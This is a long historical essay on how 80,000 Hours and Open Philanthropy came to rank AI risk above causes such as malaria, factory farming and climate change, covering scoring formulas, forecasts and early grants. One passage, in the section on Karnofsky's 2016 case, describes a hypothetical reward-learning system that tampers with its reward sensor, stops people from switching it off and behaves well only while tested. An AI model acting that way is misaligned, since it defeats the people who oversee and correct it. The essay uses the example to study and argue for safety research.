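AI comes out more than 10,000 times better than malaria because it is about 1,300 times more important and 400 times more neglected, though 50 times less tractable. If the extra spending had to continue for a century to get the 1% reduction, saving a life would cost $125, still about a hundred times less than the malaria figure. AI would rank below malaria only if the 1% estimate, the least certain number in the table, were far too high.

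The case for AI work is much stronger if future generations count. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, AI work would save a million lives per dollar. Spending on malaria would then be the better choice only if doubling the spending on AI removed less than a trillionth of the risk. For anyone who counts those lives, the result therefore depends almost entirely on importance rather than on the other two ratios.

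For a donor who counts only people alive today, the timing of a risk also matters. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that a risk falling late in the century counts for less on this view, because many of those people will already have died of other causes.

### 80,000 Hours' scores

80,000 Hours scored each problem on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times more good, so that readers could add scores instead of multiplying such unwieldy numbers. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* allows up to 16 points for scale (importance), 12 for neglectedness and 8 for solvability (tractability). A problem scores 8 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, and 4 if doubling the effort would solve 1% of it.

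In a profile from around 2017, Robert Wiblin gave AI 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 27. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe within a century at between 1 and 10%. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working directly on the problem, and that the world spent over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe. Under 80,000 Hours' conversion table, a score of 27 means that one more worker would lower existential risk by about 0.0003%, or about 24,000 expected lives. The charity told readers not to put weight on such figures and to use the scores only for comparisons.

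Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that AI scored highest of ten areas in 2016 and health in the developing world scored lowest, with the scores implying that AI was over a thousand times more promising. 80,000 Hours did not believe such differences were real. It suspected that a very high score might reflect an undetected mistake, and it had "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking only when two problems were at least four points apart.

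Rachel Sadoff, a Harvard student, criticized the scores in her 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. She complained that 80,000 Hours had not explained where its risk of up to 10% came from, and she called a 1% reduction negligible. The first complaint is fair, but the second overlooks how many people are at risk. Removing 1% of a 10% risk to nearly eight billion people would save almost eight million lives in expectation, for $10 million.

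Donors have a better reason to hesitate in Wiblin's profile, which reports "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers" in technical work. 80,000 Hours ranks problems for people choosing a career, and a field can badly need more researchers while having little use for more money. The formula measures a problem's neglectedness by dollars or by workers, but when only one of them is scarce, a score based on one is a poor guide to the value of adding the other.

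A reader, OmariZi, later asked in *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k* why AI ranked so far above factory farming when their ratings looked alike. A member of the charity's staff answered that the two had similar scores for neglectedness and solvability, but that AI ranked higher because its scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly through its possible effects on the long-run future.

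### From health to AI

80,000 Hours' ranking of problems changed a good deal over the years. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the founders started in 2009 with global health, where a donation could do perhaps 100 times as much good as one to social causes in a rich country. They then looked for larger and more neglected problems, considering first factory farming and then future generations. They wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014 and put AI first in 2016, the year a program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

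By 2022 the charity's guess at the risk from AI was about 10%, the top of Wiblin's range. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its profile from that year, also put spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, up from $9 million in 2017. The problem had become less neglected, but 80,000 Hours still ranked it first.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into its top group of problems and moved climate change down alongside global health. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* cites research that makes it hard to justify very low estimates of animals' capacity to suffer. 80,000 Hours ranked factory farming roughly level with smaller existential risks, such as nuclear weapons, but below risks, like AI, that it thought might have a 1% or greater chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

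In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went much further and decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might arrive much sooner than the charity's staff had expected five years earlier, and that there was a chance to influence it before laws and norms were settled. The charity, which called the decision "taking a bet", would keep its old articles online and go on listing other jobs, but it expected to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI.

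The three ratios do not include time. A problem that must be solved in five years gets the same score as one that can wait for fifty if their other inputs are the same, so the argument from urgency had to come from outside the formula. That argument also depends on a forecast, which the charity has since changed. Its announcement originally gave the date for AGI as "by 2030". In early 2026 the charity changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

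*80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a young reader, says the decision may be justified but complains that an organisation many people used as a general introduction changed course without enough openness or outside advice. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that other causes would be more neglected as a result and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for them.

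80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* then added the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list that January in this order: AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, "emerging challenges", great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. Most of the emerging challenges also involved AI, such as whether conscious machines might deserve moral concern.

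### How likely each catastrophe is

AI's score for scale depends on the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, which researchers have tried to estimate in several ways. In July 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute surveyed participants at its Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction before 2100. AI and weapons built with molecular nanotechnology tied as the most likely causes, at 5% each, compared with 2% for engineered pandemics and 1% for nuclear war.

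Participants gave a 5% chance that AI would kill at least a billion people, and the same 5% chance that it would kill everyone. For engineered pandemics, the two figures were 10% and 2%. Participants apparently thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would leave no survivors, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had argued.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and did not say how many people had replied. People also tend to give a higher total when they see the dangers listed one by one. In a later blog post, *Best problems to work on?*, Sandberg called nuclear war the most pressing existential risk, followed by biotechnology and then AI, though he thought AI might still be the best subject for a group like his own institute.

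In 2020 Toby Ord published a table of his own in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. He gave these chances of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

- AI whose goals conflict with ours: 1 in 10
- Engineered pandemics: 1 in 30
- Nuclear war: 1 in 1,000
- Climate change: 1 in 1,000

With the other dangers Ord considered, the total came to about 1 in 6. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He explained the figure for AI as a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Surveys of AI researchers gave some support for the 50%. The 20% was a judgement, and a reader who thinks 2% is more reasonable would put the risk from AI at 1 in 100.

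The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to try to improve on individual judgements. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had predicted short-term events unusually well, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

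The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would lead the two groups to similar answers, but they hardly moved towards each other, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. Experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The estimates for the main dangers compare as follows:

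| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 1% | none given |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | none given |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | none given |

The rows differ slightly because Ord included disasters that people survive but never recover from, while the others asked about extinction. AI still ranks first or equal first in every row, including that of the sceptical superforecasters. The estimates differ much more on how far ahead it is. Ord thought AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the other three groups thought it about five times as dangerous.

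The groups also had some ties to the movement. Ord worked at the institute that ran the 2008 conference, and about 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This might explain part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters, or it might only mean that people who already fear extinction are more likely to go to such meetings.

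By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that language models in fact reached on three tests:

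| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of AI progress. Nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100, and the results are weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can underestimate how soon a machine will pass a mathematics test and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

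In the example above, replacing the 10% risk with the superforecasters' 0.38% raises the cost of saving a life through AI work from $1.25 to about $33, still far below the $13,300 for malaria. But if spending on AI safety had also risen to $4 billion, and doubling it still removed only 1% of the risk, the cost would be about $13,200, nearly the same as for malaria.

### What effective altruists chose

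The charity 80,000 Hours scored AI a thousand times higher than health in poor countries in 2016, but more of the movement's members put poverty first. When the Effective Altruism Survey, an online questionnaire, asked them for their top cause in 2017, 601 chose poverty, nearly 41% of those who answered, and about 16% chose AI.

In the 2019 survey, poverty was still the most popular single cause. But when respondents had to choose among a few broad areas, 41% picked the long-term future, which included AI and other existential risks, and fewer picked poverty. Many members said they had changed their minds since joining, most often shifting from poverty to the long-term future. The most involved members were also the most likely to favour the long-term future.

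The survey is voluntary, so the change may partly reflect who was joining, leaving or responding. The 2019 result also depends on how the survey grouped causes, since it counted several dangers as one choice. Still, the result fits what those members were reading and hearing, as 80,000 Hours had by then been recommending work on AI for three years.

### Neglected by whom?

Neglectedness was one of AI's greatest advantages as a cause, and the movement's success was bound to reduce it. Wiblin put spending on AI safety at $3 million in 2015, and by 2020 it was about $50 million. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar would have been about one-seventeenth as valuable under the formula. 80,000 Hours can reply that other things did change, because AI advanced faster than its staff had expected. In 2026 it still counted fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce the risks, far fewer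 than worked on climate change or global health. But that reply won't always be available, and donors who chose AI because few others funded it should expect to check every few years whether it is still neglected.

*Against neglectedness*, the essay that sets out the three ratios, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. Dividing by present spending makes sense if each doubling of the money solves about the same share of the problem, so that going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish in this way because people take the best opportunities first. There are exceptions, such as a vaccine that does nothing until someone pays for the last trial. People may also have good reason to neglect a problem if nobody knows how to solve it. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill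 health, but few institutes work directly on preventing it, largely because many scientists think it is too hard.

Spending on each problem is also hard to estimate, and 80,000 Hours' own pages give very different figures for pandemics. Its 2024 update puts climate finance at $1.265 trillion a year, about ten times the funding for biosecurity, which implies roughly $127 billion for biosecurity. Where it explains how it ranks problems, 80,000 Hours says that spending to prevent the worst pandemics is probably below $10 billion. Its 2026 list gives $1 billion to $2 billion for engineered pandemics. These figures presumably cover different kinds of work, since a hospital's defences against flu help a little against an engineered virus. But using the smallest figure instead of the largest raises the neglectedness score for pandemics by about four points, as large a gap as 80,000 Hours requires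 before it trusts a ranking.

The charity responds by counting only money spent to solve the problem and letting the solvability score reflect everything else. If other people's work is already dealing with a problem, doubling the deliberate effort will achieve less. This is consistent, but it moves the difficulty into the score that is hardest to estimate. The three ratios are supposed to help with AI, but nobody knows what twice the money would achieve there. Anybody who does know this for malaria can calculate the cost per life without the ratios.

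Errors in the three inputs multiply as well. If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which is about as large as AI's lead over health in 2016. The problem ranked first in a long list is also the most likely to owe its rank to an overestimate, a danger Karnofsky had warned GiveWell's readers about in 2011.

The people who check the guesses may share the same assumptions. A commenter on *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* noted that all six external advisers listed on the 80,000 Hours website had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. A staff member replied that the charity had many other advisers who were not listed.

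### The case of climate change

80,000 Hours ranks climate change low partly because so many people already work on it, and partly because the organisation doubts that warming could end civilisation. In 2014, governments' policies were projected to lead to about 3.9°C of warming by 2100. By 2024 the projection had fallen to about 2.7°C. One study cited by 80,000 Hours projects 83 million extra deaths by the end of the century if warming reaches 4.1°C, but 9 million if it stays at 2.4°C. The lower figure averages out to fewer deaths a year than malaria causes now.

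The charity adds that people will keep getting richer and better at farming. At 5°C of warming, maize yields near the equator might fall by 24%, but overall crop yields have risen by around 200% since 1961. If the economy grows by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people will be about six times richer than today. If climate damage cut that by 30%, they would still be 4.2 times richer.

Some specialists think this kind of reasoning misses the main danger. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and ten colleagues, several of them leading climate scientists, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to warming above 3°C and had not ruled out human extinction. They worried most about indirect effects. For example, failed harvests might lead to wars between nuclear powers, or a society weakened by heat might not recover from a pandemic.

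The charity's figures on crops and incomes are no answer to this, because they depend on trade, research and government carrying on much as they do now. Yet Kemp and his colleagues did not show that a collapse was likely. They called for more research on it, and their argument gives a donor a stronger reason to pay for studies of extreme warming than for another solar farm. They could also argue that this narrower subject is neglected. 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. The comparison between "risks from AI" and all of climate change, with its $1.265 trillion a year, therefore favours AI from the start.

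### How many hens to a child

Even perfect information about risks and spending would leave moral questions open. According to 80,000 Hours, one campaign spent about $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and spared around a billion chickens from life in a cage, at less than nine cents a bird. At that rate, a donor with $5,000 can spare about 59,000 hens or save one child. Further research into chickens or charities cannot settle which is better. Some people would choose the hens if there were enough of them. Others think that no number of hens could outweigh a child's life, or that people owe more to other people than to animals, however many animals there are.

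To rank these problems on one scale, 80,000 Hours has to weigh extinction risk against other harms. It gives 14 points both to reducing the risk of extinction by 1% and to giving the world a billion more years of healthy life every year. It cites extreme poverty as an example of a problem that size. A strict follower of Bostrom would give reducing extinction risk vastly more points, and a donor who counts only living people might give it fewer. The charity says that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend heavily on values, and it invites readers to use their own.

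It also defends comparing causes, on the grounds that someone who refuses to do so will still give to one and not another, only with less thought. This is true of a donor making a single donation, but a large foundation can divide its money among different moral outlooks, as Open Philanthropy did.

80,000 Hours says factory farming and global health would rise in its ranking if it stopped giving special weight to future generations, catastrophes and uncertain long shots, and no longer expected AI to transform the world soon. If it also stopped considering animal welfare, global health might come first. But if it gave up only its concern for animals and future people, and still thought transformative AI could arrive as soon as 2030, AI and engineered pandemics would plausibly stay at the top because they endanger people already alive.

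## Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority, 2015 to 2021

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky advised donors not to give to the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. By 2016, he was preparing to spend part of a large fortune on the same problem. He ran Open Philanthropy, which had begun in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a search for promising donations whose effects were harder to test than those of donations for malaria nets. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

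### A shallow investigation

Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes in stages, starting with a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a field to decide whether it deserved more research. They began one on AI in January 2014, paused it when they heard about the upcoming conference in Puerto Rico, and published it in 2015.

After investigating, Open Philanthropy considered two kinds of danger plausible. People might lose control of a machine whose goals conflicted with their interests, as Bostrom had argued. Or a government might use machines that worked exactly as intended for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, thought the effect of AI on relations between armed states might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. MIRI and Bostrom's institute had focused on it much less than on loss of control.

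The staff had also looked for a good argument against preparing. They talked to senior computer scientists and read an online debate about *Superintelligence*, but found the critics largely unconvincing. Many were rebutting a claim Bostrom had not made, that machines would become conscious and turn on people out of anger.

One step in the staff's reasoning was weak. Leading AI researchers had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, but it was unclear whether they shared Bostrom's fears. The staff wrote that if the researchers did, this was a reason to take the danger more seriously, and if they did not, they had probably signed without thinking much about the question, which was also a reason for concern. Because the staff would have drawn the same conclusion whatever the researchers believed, the signatures were not evidence for it.

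The staff did not know when machines would match people, whether the first powerful ones would act by themselves or only give advice, or how fast they would go from below human ability to far above it. Chess programs had taken decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Donors also faced their own risk, that early efforts would prove redundant because other people would do the important work later, when the danger was closer and easier to understand. The investigation ended with a list of open questions, including which technical research would help most, who should do it, and whether misuse or loss of control was the bigger threat.

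MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were each spending only about $1 million a year, but Karnofsky was not sure the cause was still neglected, because the events that had impressed him, such as Elon Musk's $10 million gift, might have impressed other donors too. During 2015 he helped fund the Future of Life Institute's grants and paid Daniel Dewey, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the field. He decided there was still plenty of room for more funding.

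### One chance in ten

In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a system need not be a superintelligence. It might be much better than people at scientific research and poor at most other things. To help readers judge whether transformative AI had arrived, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

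- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit with causing such a change.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker.
- It makes possible surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI that is itself the main cause of such a change.

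Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

He started with surveys of researchers. The one he considered most useful, from 2014, asked by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that people had answered without much thought, and that those who responded were unusually enthusiastic. Comparisons between computers and the brain suggested that affordable machines might soon have as much raw processing power as a person, or might have it already, but this was little help in predicting when anyone would know how to use it.

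He relied more on recent progress in deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. The best program's error rate on a standard image recognition test had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Similar methods were improving speech recognition, translation and video game play.

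This mattered because people disagreed about how AI would advance. Many assumed every intellectual skill would need its own specialised method, in which case progress would be slow. Others thought a few general methods might work for almost everything. Karnofsky asked Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers who were his friends, to list the main abilities nobody yet knew how to give a machine. Three more researchers joined them. Their list did not look especially long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, their opinions pointed to a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky thought deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of the same importance might be enough.

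Outsiders could not check this part of the case because the list was unpublished. The people who wrote it were friends, or colleagues of friends, who were willing to spend months on speculative questions. Karnofsky admitted all this and said he did not expect the post to convince a sceptical reader.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that AI researchers had been wrong before. Luke Muehlhauser, who now worked for him, had studied old forecasts and found at least one period, before the mid-1970s, when researchers expected much faster progress than they achieved. Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance he would have believed them. But most researchers had been fairly cautious since then, so he saw only one clear false alarm. He thought this justified discounting researchers' optimism somewhat, but not ignoring it.

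A change on the scale of the industrial revolution might still seem too extraordinary to deserve 10%. Karnofsky replied that there had been two in the past 10,000 years, and that surveys implied at least a 90% chance of transformative AI within 200 years. Each of these facts suggests a rough figure for a period of 20 years:

- Two revolutions in 10,000 years: 2 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4%
- A 90% chance in 200 years, with the same risk every year: 1 − 0.1^(20 ÷ 200) = 21%

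The first estimate is probably too low, since each revolution sped up innovation and so made another more likely. The second depends on the surveys Karnofsky distrusted. His 10% falls between them. Which estimate a reader chooses will depend mostly on how much weight they give to researchers' opinions.

Karnofsky had to explain why this was not Pascal's mugging, which he had spent years warning donors about. He answered that he had reached his estimate for transformative AI by investigating, and that the investigation could have lowered it. For example, he would have chosen a much smaller figure if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. This is a good answer for the arrival of transformative AI, but it does not cover the chance that a particular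 grant will make the technology safer, which he had found the hardest probability to estimate in 2010.

By December 2026, just over half of the 20 years had passed. AI had proved famous conjectures in mathematics and was writing most of the leading laboratories' code, so the first part of Karnofsky's definition looked far closer to being met than it had in 2016. But people still steered much of that work, and AI could not do most jobs unaided, so it had not clearly satisfied any of the three parts. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay for Open Philanthropy, Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the 10% had "felt very bold at the time". They thought some of the organisation's early views now looked accurate or even conservative. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus by then expected artificial general intelligence, a related milestone, around June 2033.

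No single outcome can show whether the right figure in 2016 was 10% or 40%, but later progress has supported the idea behind it. Karnofsky's advisers had thought that a few general methods might achieve a lot. In 2017 researchers at Google invented the transformer, a general design for neural networks, and companies have since used it to build systems that write, program and do mathematics.

### Important, neglected and perhaps tractable

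In a second post that month, Karnofsky applied Open Philanthropy's three criteria. He considered the cause important because transformative AI might give enormous power to terrorists or dictators, or might cause a catastrophe by accident. He was less concerned about job losses, which he thought would probably come gradually and leave time to respond. He did not think the systems of 2016 were dangerous, and he expected AI to do more good than harm overall, for example in medicine and science.

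His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to get as much reward as possible. DeepMind had used it to train a program to play Atari games, with the score as the reward. A far more capable system acting in the real world might learn that it could maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that measured it, then preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. The system might behave perfectly in tests, because it would attempt this only once it had learned enough about the world to succeed.

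Karnofsky guessed that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. MIRI supported the same cause but thought the danger was much greater. A year earlier, it had told Dylan Matthews's readers that catastrophe was highly probable if research stayed on course.

Karnofsky considered the risks neglected. He noted that the few groups working on them had little contact with mainstream AI research, and that academic researchers had little to gain professionally from the subject. Musk was now busy with OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale.

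Tractability had long been Karnofsky's greatest reservation. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that present-day research would be useless. The possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years weakened that belief, because researchers might then build it with existing methods. So did his advisers' descriptions of problems that people could work on immediately, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its reward. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three colleagues set out several of these problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that many AI researchers read. Karnofsky also thought that even if the research proved useless, funding it would train people who might be needed later.

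There was little to fund yet, so making AI a priority at first meant spending senior staff's time. Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well for their opinions, and 25 agreed to talk. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, partly because several well-known researchers who were probably sceptical had declined. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He also worried that publicity would frighten people and lead to premature regulation, which he thought would do more harm than good.

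His argument left out much of what donors had heard before. He did not appeal to the trillions of people who might live in the future, so someone who cared only about people already alive could accept it. He did not assume an intelligence explosion. He also did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, how much a grant might reduce it, or the lives saved per dollar. Leaving out these estimates was consistent with his warnings in 2011 against trusting rough calculations. But it left readers with no figures to dispute beyond the 10%, so they had to trust his judgement, which he had once refused to do with the Singularity Institute's.

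### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of mind in September 2016, in a blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. One question had guided his thinking since 2007: if the danger from AI was real, why did hardly any computer scientists say so? He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments but couldn't be bothered to give them. His own idea of "tool AI", a program that gives advice and never acts, seemed likely to be one of those counterarguments.

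After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to doubt this. Most of his friends' colleagues either had never considered the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, found it a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky thought the critics' replies were poor, and none of those he read used his own argument about tools. Reports from Puerto Rico convinced him that no academic field had real expertise on the risks, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

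This is a sensible reason to stop treating the experts' silence as evidence against the danger, though it is not evidence that the danger exists. With that objection removed, arguments Karnofsky had always found interesting could count for more.

His objections of 2012 fared differently:

| Objection in 2012 | Karnofsky's view in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Few impressive people endorse the institute's arguments | Withdrawn as evidence against the arguments, because the relevant experts did not exist |
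| People can build safe tools in place of agents | Weakened, because reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build, and deep learning made programs hard to understand |
| AI will change too much for early research to help | Mostly withdrawn |
| A tiny chance of a vast payoff does not justify a donation | Kept, but he found that leading staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute did not argue this way |
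| The institute is badly run | Partly withdrawn, because MIRI had improved |

He did not return to his prediction that even a carefully designed Friendly superintelligence would probably end in disaster.

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about how people achieve important things. In 2007 he believed they did so mainly through "feedback loops", by trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. Jeff Kaufman had used the same idea in 2015 to argue for malaria nets over AI research. Karnofsky had since read about the history of philanthropy and science, and was surprised by how often people succeeded by reasoning about a distant goal. He mentioned Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used simple arguments to defend the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality when most people opposed them.

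Examples like these are easy to collect, since people remember the reformers who turned out to be right. Karnofsky said he had tried to allow for this bias, but he had no count of the failures. He still thought that effective altruists undervalued feedback, and that donors with little time could reasonably stick to GiveWell's health charities.

Karnofsky was now much closer to the people he had once doubted. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with him about existential risk in 2010, worked for Open Philanthropy and shared a house with him. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a minor part in his change of view, though people are poor judges of such influences on themselves. His friendships became a bigger issue the following year.

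### Dividing money among worldviews

After accepting AI as a cause, Karnofsky had to decide how much of Open Philanthropy's money it should get. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he defined a "worldview" as a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. A person who values future generations as much as the present one may put catastrophic risks first, one who gives moral weight to chickens may put factory farming first, and one who wants solid evidence may choose malaria nets. Karnofsky found all of these worldviews plausible and proposed to spend substantial sums on each.

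The obvious objection is that a donor who wants to do the most good should back the best worldview and ignore the rest. If one cause might be 10,000 times better than another, even a 1% chance that this is true makes it the better bet. Karnofsky's reply depends on diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field as small as AI safety, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a foundation has ten units of money and ten worldviews to choose from. One unit does 1 unit of good under each of nine worldviews and 5 under the tenth:

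- Everything on the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units of good
- One unit of money on each: (9 × 1) + 5 = 14 units of good

Spreading the money does more good, even though one worldview is five times better than the others. The result reverses if the best is more than nine times better, because doubling its value then adds more than the other nine combined. Bostrom's figures imply that preventing extinction is millions of times better than funding a health charity, so a donor who takes them literally should not diversify. Karnofsky did not take them literally, and thought the worldviews were probably "in the same ballpark" once he allowed for everything he might have misunderstood.

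He had another argument that does not require comparing human lives with hens' lives. People with different values who do not yet know which of them will become rich might agree that whoever does will give some money to each of the others' favourite causes. Under the same guess about returns, a rich donor who spends only a tenth of the fortune on a favourite cause still achieves half as much there as by spending it all, and the other causes gain far more than that one loses.

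Diversifying also meant that Open Philanthropy would have experienced staff ready if its leaders changed their minds again, and that it could advise donors with different values. Working on several long shots made it more likely that at least one would succeed, and if they all failed, this would be a sign of bad judgement. Karnofsky recommended diversifying only to large foundations, because someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year would not run into diminishing returns and should choose the best cause.

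For AI, this meant that a grant had to look good by the standards of people who worried about catastrophes, and be at least reasonably likely to compete with other uses of the money, such as giving cash to poor people. It did not have to beat malaria nets in a direct comparison. In causes that seemed especially promising or neglected, Open Philanthropy would fund opportunities that were merely "reasonably strong". But it still had to decide how much money each worldview should get, which is the original comparison in another form. *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) proposed dividing the money into "buckets" using three criteria, none of which has an agreed measure: how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what would be fair between them.

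### A professor and a mathematics institute

Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grant in August 2016, giving $5,555,550 over five years to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Staff considered him more concerned about the risks than any other mainstream academic of his standing. They hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science, where students could learn about it and build careers. Successful philanthropists, they noted, had often created new fields this way. The grant probably made a difference, because Russell had grants for his own research but did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and staff knew of no other likely funder. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. In 2021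 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with almost $12 million over another five years, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.

MIRI was harder to evaluate. Its main research programme, "Agent Foundations", used logic and mathematics to study how an ideally reliable machine would reason, including how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it had not had time to prove. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and sent the written ones to its technical advisers, who included Amodei and Paul Christiano. Eight outside academics also wrote reviews. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the programme would make AI safer.

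The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy summed up the five results as work that a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the possibility that had persuaded Karnofsky to make AI a priority. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not the work was good, because they would not have time to understand it. That may be true, but the explanation gave donors no way to tell whether the work was good.

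Beckstead and his colleagues gave MIRI $500,000 for one year instead of the $1.5 million a year they had considered, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. They wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of machines' goals in detail as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did. They also thought their assessment might be wrong and that the field needed some pessimists, and they felt they owed MIRI's staff something for the time the review had taken. MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as the largest it had ever received. The next year a respected machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", one of the five results, and Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million over two years.

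### A seat on OpenAI's board

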